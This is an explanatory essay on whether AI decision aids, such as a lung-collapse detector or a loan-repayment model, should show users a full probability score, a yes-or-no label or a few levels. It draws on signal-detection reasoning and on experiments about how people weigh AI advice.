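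Coarse output can also direct attention. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models a person who must spend a fixed amount of effort to start reviewing a case. The best advice then depends on where review becomes worthwhile, and fine distinctions elsewhere on the scale don't matter. A message such as "look at this one" could even cover films at both 45% and 55%, which an ordinary yes-or-no label would separate. Dreyfuss and Hoong also list *rational inattention*, the deliberate rationing of attention when thinking takes effort, among the things that can hold back people working with AI (citing Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024).

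A related worry is that people stop looking carefully when the machine's answer seems certain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this in an online fact-checking experiment (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025). In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true after seeing a probability derived from GPT-4o, and they could search the web. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the probability indicated certainty than when it was 50%.

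Looking less carefully when the score is extreme is partly sensible, because a person's own evidence rarely changes the right answer in those cases. It becomes harmful if people also look less carefully at close calls. If the radiologist and the detector each have a d' of 1, the score loses its advantage over a label if showing the score lowers the radiologist's d' to 0.83 on every film and showing a label doesn't lower it at all.

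That condition is doubtful. In the second stage, 2,000 people each judged statements under several arrangements, including one that reduced the AI's probability to three levels. They spent about 45 seconds whether they saw three levels or the full probability (the difference was 0.1 seconds), and they searched the web equally often. Both formats reduced effort by roughly a tenth compared with no AI, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the lost effort only slightly weakened people's own evidence.

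*Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) relays an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a lower-quality AI or none. But the groups differed in the quality of the AI, so the result doesn't show that a coarser display of the same AI's output would have kept recruiters alert.

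### Evidence that both have seen

The objection from double counting is stronger. In the earlier example of shared errors, the radiologist has a d' of 1, the software has a d' of 2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If the radiologist treats the two sources as independent, the combined d' falls from the software's own 2.00 to 1.89 with the score, but only to 1.97 with the label. The loss is smaller with the label because the radiologist cannot tell which of the software's answers are close calls and so overrules it less often.

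Real radiologists seem to both double count shared information and trust the AI too little. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, who found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap with their own information. If the radiologist in the example also gives the software only half its proper weight, the combined d' is 1.73 with the score and 1.75 with the label. The format then hardly matters, and both results are far below the software's d' alone. The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance.

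Double counting gives the label an advantage when the software is the better detector and the radiologist ought to defer to it. When the two are equally good, the label has no such advantage, because the radiologist's weights are still correct. Another remedy is to reduce the overlap. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher suggests training AI on information that people are not already using, so that its evidence is independent of theirs.

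Dreyfuss and Hoong tested an extreme case of overlap. They gave 149 loan specialists, with an average of 12 years in the field, simplified versions of real loan applications. The specialists earned a bonus for approving loans that the applicants had repaid on time and denying the others. The AI had all the information the specialists saw, and their own judgment added nothing to its estimate of the probability of repayment. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions.

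| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's probability | 70% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 67% |

This is direct evidence that a label can beat a score. The 4-point difference shrinks to 2.9, with a standard error of 1.4, after allowing for how hard each application was, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit also depended on the threshold, since the other two labels were no better than having no AI. Anyone who had always followed the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The label helped because it led people to defer to the AI more often, and they had no good reason to overrule it.

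### Coarsening the message on purpose

Pooling can correct a decision by making a weak recommendation seem stronger. In the opening example, film A scored just above the threshold, although the radiologist saw signs of a healthy lung. If the software has already taken those signs into account, the chance of a collapse is 55%, and the right answer is yes. A radiologist who sees the score and counts the signs again estimates 29% and says no. If the same radiologist sees only "flag", they estimate 64% and say yes. Film B has a much higher score and gets a yes either way. By giving both films the same label, the designer uses film B's strong evidence to support the weak recommendation on film A.

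If the radiologist's impression is independent of the software's evidence, the same pooling causes a mistake, because 29% is then the correct figure for film A. So the designer must know how much the two sources overlap before deciding whether the radiologist needs correcting. It also matters whether people trust the software too much or too little, and how strong their own evidence tends to be.

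Dreyfuss and Hoong show that if the designer knew the user's own evidence, the best message for a biased user would be a label that splits the score in two, and it would work better than the full score. The designer usually doesn't know that evidence, in which case they recommend the threshold the software would use alone, on two conditions: a small change in the threshold should have little effect on who follows the label, and the people who follow it should have evidence typical of all users. The second condition can fail when the signal is rare. If one film in ten shows a collapsed lung, the label determines the radiologist's decision mostly on films that already look fairly suspicious to them, so the best threshold for the radiologist and software together is lower than the best one for the software alone.

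*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives a stricter test. Coarse categories achieve the best possible outcome for a biased user only if they are *safe*, meaning the user acts correctly despite the bias, and *lossless*, meaning they preserve the full value of the original information for the decision. A yes-or-no label fails the second requirement whenever a radiologist with independent evidence should treat films A and B differently. Braghieri also finds that biased use is hardest to mitigate in the decisions where information is most valuable to a rational user.

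Agarwal and colleagues measure the effect of the bias rather than guess at the bias itself. They plot how often people are right at each probability the AI displays. Replacing two probabilities with their average leaves expected accuracy unchanged where this curve is straight, lowers it where the curve bends upwards, and raises it where the curve bends downwards. To find the best categories, a designer needs only this curve and how often each probability occurs.

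The measured curve gave no reason to pool the AI's probabilities into a label. People were right 72.3% of the time with the full probability and 68.9% without the AI. They still gave the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, mostly because they were overconfident in that evidence. In the first stage, 16% of the statements that people called certainly true were false. Feedback on people's own accuracy might therefore help more than displaying the AI's output differently.

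The method assumes that accuracy depends only on the average probability a message conveys. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that this assumption fails when human and AI evidence overlap, as it did in their experiment. The correlation between the two was low in the fact-checking task (0.13 to 0.20), which may explain why the score worked as well there as a coarser message. Where the assumption holds, the curve remains useful when the AI changes. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues combined the curve with the probabilities of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that the best team would be negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

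A designer who knows that people underreact to a score could also exaggerate it. If radiologists gave every log likelihood ratio half its proper weight, doubling the displayed log ratio would produce ideal decisions. But the display would be false, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade as people learn this. A label with a published threshold accurately reports whether the score passed it, which is one reason Dreyfuss and Hoong prefer coarsening the score.

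### Displays between a label and a score

Three levels are the best-tested compromise between a label and a full score. The fact-checking experiment grouped the AI's probabilities into three ranges and showed people the average of each (24%, 57% or 81%). People were right 72.5% of the time, practically as often as when they saw the full probability. The experiment doesn't show whether words or colours would work equally well, because the levels appeared as percentages. Three levels also limit the damage from drift, because even the top level has a fixed weight.

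Another option is to show the label and reveal the score on request. When the stakes are balanced and the threshold is at the midpoint, the score cannot change the answer if the radiologist's own evidence agrees with the label. In theory, a radiologist who looks up the score only after disagreeing with the label can therefore do as well as one who sees every score. That radiologist would need the score for 43% of films if both radiologist and software have a d' of 1, and for 27% if both have a d' of 2. If the decision requires a likelihood ratio other than 1, the radiologist's provisional cut-off and the software's threshold, both expressed as likelihood ratios, have to multiply to that ratio. For a ratio of 9, for example, both could be 3.

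People may not ask for the score when they should. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let the specialists choose an assistant for further decisions at the end of their experiment, 69 chose the probability, 45 a label and 35 no AI. Among those who had done best with a label, only 31% chose one, and half chose the probability. Ten decisions per condition are too few to establish what suits each person, but the result gives little reason to rely on users' choices. Software could instead reveal the score automatically whenever a radiologist's recorded first impression conflicts with the label.

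Even a hospital that shows only labels should store the scores. Once diagnoses are known, it can use them to recalibrate the software, check for drift and calculate how well a different threshold would have worked.
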